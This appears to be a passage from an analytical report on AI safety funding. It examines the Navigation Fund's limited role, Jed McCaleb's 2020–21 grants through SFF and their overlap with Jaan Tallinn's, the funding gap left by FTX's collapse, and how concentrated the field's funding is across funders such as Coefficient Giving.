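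A new organisation can apply to SFF for a Speculation Grant. Receiving one guarantees a place in the next main round, and over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so an applicant who doesn't get one has little chance later. SFF can also withdraw a recommendation after announcing it, as it did in October 2026 because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Founders with larger plans can approach Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million for new organisations that address catastrophic risks from AI.

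Coefficient is the most likely source of a very large grant for an established group. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Longview had no open call in November 2026, so a group would have to wait for Longview's researchers to contact it.

An AI safety group can still fill in the Navigation Fund's introduction form, but a grant is too uncertain to plan around. Even Granted AI, which advertises AI safety grants from the fund, warns that its listing may be out of date.

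## Whether it diversified funding after FTX, and whom it funded alongside others

The Navigation Fund has no known grants in AI safety, so it did not visibly diversify the field's funding after FTX collapsed. Its announced $20 million a year would have made a real difference in 2023 and 2024, but very little by 2025, when Coefficient was giving far more. McCaleb personally supported AI safety groups alongside Jaan Tallinn in 2020 and 2021, before the fund existed.

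### What the collapse cost the field

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit; $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory; and $250,000 to AI Impacts, a forecasting group, for a survey on when AI will outperform people. Some recipients may never have received the full amount.

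FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many grantees that had received money since mid-August had to return it, because US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some payments from the 90 days before filing. The field also lost the grants it had expected in later years. At the pace of its first months, the Future Fund would have given AI safety about $55 million to $65 million a year, so the Navigation Fund's $20 million could have replaced about a third of that.

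By mid-2023, alignment research grantmakers were reporting more good projects than they could fund, the reverse of earlier years. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme financed mainly by Tallinn, attracted about 600 applications for a planned $5 million. In September the LTFF estimated that it would be $450,000 a month short for the next six months. FTX's collapse only partly explained the shortage. Open Philanthropy had also stopped funding the LTFF directly and was instead matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, and the field had grown.

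Open Philanthropy was more short of staff than of money. In September 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who makes such grants there, later acknowledged that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical work. But Favaloro added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. More money alone might therefore have helped less than the reported funding gaps suggest, and the programme officer the Navigation Fund wanted to hire could have mattered as much as its budget.

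### Money, independence and judgement

A funder can diversify a field's funding by adding money, by adding money from an independent source, or by judging differently what to support. It may do one of these without the others. For example, Open Philanthropy's growth after 2023 brought the field a great deal of money, but the source and the judgement stayed the same.

Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which can give billions, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If they follow its advice, grantees get money from more sources, but one team's views still shape much of the field. By contrast, when Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, put $29.0 million into SFF's 2026 main round, SFF's recommenders helped decide where it went.

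The Navigation Fund could have diversified the field in all three ways. McCaleb's fortune is separate from those of Moskovitz and Tallinn, and the fund planned to have its own AI officer.

### How a second funder can bring in more than it gives

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their income to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. For such a group, a dollar from another funder can allow it to receive about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

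Suppose a policy group needs $2 million a year and will take at most half of its income from Good Ventures. Other donors give $600,000, so Good Ventures can also give $600,000, and the group has $1.2 million. If a new funder then gives $200,000, Good Ventures can raise its grant by the same amount, which increases the group's income by $400,000 to $1.6 million.

A lower ceiling weakens the effect. If the group accepts no more than 40 per cent of its funding from Good Ventures, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents more from Good Ventures. In general, with a ceiling of *c*, each outside dollar lets it accept *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars more. The effect ends once the group has all the money it can use, and it requires Good Ventures to want to give more.

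AI safety as a whole probably gains less than the group does. Good Ventures might have spent the extra $200,000 on another safety project, in which case the new gift only moves that money to a grantee Coefficient likes better. Coefficient estimated that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was recruiting donors at the time, so the estimate calls for some caution, but grantees' limits on their own funding are a good reason to expect some advantage.

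The source of funding matters most in policy work. Coefficient Giving says, for example, that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones. The Navigation Fund would have offered independence from Good Ventures, but it had a stake in Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips, so a group campaigning for limits on AI computing power could reasonably have hesitated to take its money. Coefficient tries to avoid such conflicts. By default, it and Good Ventures donate their equity in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, Manifund reports.

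### What $20 million a year would have changed

One measure of funder concentration is the largest funder's share of the money. Another is the sum of every funder's squared share, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index equals 1 if one funder provides everything and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts.

Manifund has 2025 figures for eight funders. These include the six in the earlier table that gave money that year. The other figures are about $15 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $6 million through Manifund itself. The total is about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72 per cent. The squared shares of all eight funders add up to 0.54, with Coefficient accounting for 0.52 and the other seven for 0.02.

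The table shows what another $20 million would have done in each year. The 2023 row uses about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4 million from the LTFF. The 2024 row uses the totals given earlier for Coefficient, SFF, Longview and the LTFF, with Longview at its upper limit of $30 million.

| Year | Largest funder's share | With $20 million more | Sum of squared shares | With $20 million more |
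|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57% | 46% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 2024 | 69% | 64% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 2025 | 72% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The table covers different sets of funders and grants in each of the three years, so it can't show whether the field became more concentrated over time. Comparisons within each row are more reliable. In 2023 the fund's money would have been two thirds of what SFF gave and would have reduced Open Philanthropy's share to below half of the total. But the fund only opened that November, so 2024 is the first year it could realistically have spent the full amount.

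By 2025, the Navigation Fund's effect on Coefficient's share of funding is small, however one counts Coefficient's giving. With the cautious figure of $350 million, that share would have fallen from 69 to 66 per cent. In the $566 million field, reducing it to half would have taken about $252 million extra from other funders, more than twelve times the Navigation Fund's announced budget.

If each dollar from the fund had led Good Ventures to give another, Coefficient's share in 2025 would have been 71 per cent, hardly lower than without the fund. Individual grantees would have depended less on Good Ventures, but the field would have depended on it almost as much.

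### Who did broaden the field

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund came closest to doing what the Navigation Fund had seemed to promise. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has raised over $30 million and made more than 150 grants. Coefficient Giving admitted it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants as AI improved, and said it was glad that Zhang's fund had been supporting some of this work independently. This is good evidence that a second funder's judgement can be valuable, because Coefficient was acknowledging its own mistake.

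Longview and Macroscopic also gave the field substantial money in 2025, and the Astralis Foundation has become important since. No single donor dominates Astralis, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through the new GTR AI Safety Fund. Even if spread over only three years, that is less per year than the Navigation Fund's announced $20 million.

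SFF encourages other donors through its matching pledges. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists diversifying the funding landscape and making grantees more independent among the pledges' aims. A pledge gives a grantee a reason to look for new donors, although a large match from Tallinn can also leave it more dependent on him.

Coefficient plans to give more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, but its share will fall to about 54 per cent, and the sum of squared shares to 0.33, if all 13 funders in Manifund's table give what Manifund expects. Some of the expected amounts are targets or guesses, and a few include money for other causes. The largest new amount, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is independent of Good Ventures, but the foundation is a major shareholder in an AI company, so its money may be unsuitable for groups that scrutinise the industry.

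### McCaleb's gifts through SFF

McCaleb personally funded grants in four Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rounds in 2020 and 2021. The grant list on SFF's home page has 23 grants under his name, worth $993,000 in all. His grants in the four rounds totaled $250,000, $250,000, $243,000 and $250,000, which suggests a fixed budget of about $250,000 per round. Tallinn's grants in the same rounds totaled about $22 million.

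In the first round McCaleb gave ten groups $10,000 to $50,000 each, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($40,000), the discussion site LessWrong ($30,000) and AI Impacts ($20,000). In the second, $144,000 of the $250,000 went to the Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre (SFF, *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). McCaleb therefore supported the Topos Institute personally well before the Navigation Fund was set up.

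About $119,000 of the money went to four groups that mainly work on subjects other than AI safety: Expii (mathematics education), New Science (life sciences research), RadicalxChange (democracy and markets) and The Roots of Progress (the history of technology).

The last and largest grant was $250,000 in late 2021 for a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither McCaleb nor the Navigation Fund has appeared in any SFF round since. McCaleb had therefore stopped donating through SFF before FTX collapsed.

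The published list may be incomplete, because in some of these rounds a single recommender could keep a grant off it and the donor could still make the grant. SFF also warned that some published grants might fall through for practical reasons.

### What the overlap with Tallinn means

In 22 of the 23 cases where McCaleb funded a recipient, Tallinn funded the same recipient in the same round. The exception was McCaleb's $10,000 grant to the Future of Humanity Foundation. One of the 22 is debatable. SFF's home page lists a $253,000 grant from Tallinn to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also received $17,000 from McCaleb. But SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes Tallinn's grant as support for two researchers working with the centre, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart. If they count as a different recipient, the overlap is 21 of 23.

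Such a high overlap is unsurprising, since both donors used the same recommenders and applications. A project was likely to get money from both if a recommender they both trusted valued it highly. In the two 2021 rounds, Tallinn funded every recipient on the list, so McCaleb could hardly have avoided an overlap. The late 2020 round is more informative, because Tallinn funded all five of McCaleb's recipients but only three of the eight that SFF supported from its own account. McCaleb was probably either following recommenders whom Tallinn also trusted or helping to pay for grants that Tallinn wanted to make.

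The late 2021 round looks like the second case. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $250,000 from McCaleb and $248,000 from Tallinn for the Berkeley collaboration. The amounts are so close that the donors may have split a total of about $500,000.

That wouldn't make McCaleb's gift redundant. If Tallinn would otherwise have paid the whole amount, McCaleb's share left Tallinn with $250,000 for other applicants. If not, the collaboration received more than it otherwise would have. The gift would have added nothing only if Tallinn had cut his total giving in response, and the records don't show whether he did.

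SFF's recommenders also saw good uses for more money than Tallinn was giving. After the 2025 round, SFF published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommends additional amounts and invites other donors to pay them. McCaleb's grants thus gave the field some money from a second source, but added little independent judgement.

### SFF's other rounds with several funders

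SFF's late 2019 round had two funders, Tallinn and SFF itself, according to SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). This contradicts Manifund's description of the 2026 main round as the first that SFF ran for more than one funder. The next table lists the funders who joined Tallinn in later rounds.

| Round | Funders besides Tallinn |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | McCaleb, $250,000; SFF's own account, $650,000 |
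| Late 2020 | McCaleb, $250,000; SFF's own account, $650,000 |
| Early 2021 | McCaleb, $243,000 |
| Late 2021 | McCaleb, $250,000; Casey and Family Foundation, $500,000 |
| Both 2022 rounds and early 2023 | None |
| Late 2023 | Future of Life Institute, $1.5 million |
| 2024, main round | None |
| 2024, hardware round | Future of Life Institute, $1.0 million; Blake Borgeson, $400,000 |
| 2025 | None |
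| 2026, main round | Moskovitz, $29.0 million |

The second funder's contribution was larger in 2026 than before, at 46 per cent of the money recommended. Manifund may have looked only at the preceding main rounds, which Tallinn alone funded.

Donors in the same round don't always support the same groups. The 2024 hardware round was for work on building safety controls into AI chips. Tallinn mostly funded companies, while the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, mostly funded universities, and they had no recipients in common. Borgeson added a smaller amount to every grant. But in late 2023, all four of the institute's grantees also received money from Tallinn, though one received only $1,000 from him and $252,000 from the institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

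Counting shared grantees can exaggerate how much two donors agree. In 2026, Tallinn also funded every group that Moskovitz funded through SFF, but Dovetail, for example, received $1 million from Moskovitz and only $19,000 from Tallinn.

### Whom the Navigation Fund itself supports alongside others

The Navigation Fund has no known AI safety grantee in common with Coefficient, SFF, Longview or Macroscopic. The research group Simplex, which Astera supports, would count as a shared grantee only if the fund and Astera were treated as the same organisation. SFF recommended $74,000 for Simplex in 2024 and $647,000 in 2026, of which $397,000 came from Moskovitz. Simplex therefore has at least three sources of money.

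The fund's clearest shared grantee is New York University's centre on the minds of animals and AI systems, which it endowed together with Macroscopic. It also joined Macroscopic and Longview in the Digital Sentience Consortium, so it added a large new source of money to the field of digital sentience, which is much smaller than AI safety.

The Navigation Fund probably also shares grantees in farm animal welfare, which Coefficient and Macroscopic fund too. But its tax returns don't list the final recipients of most of this money. SFF held a separate animal welfare round in 2026, with $2 million to $4 million planned, and had not published the results by 1 November. Any shared grantees in that round would not add to the Navigation Fund's record on AI safety.
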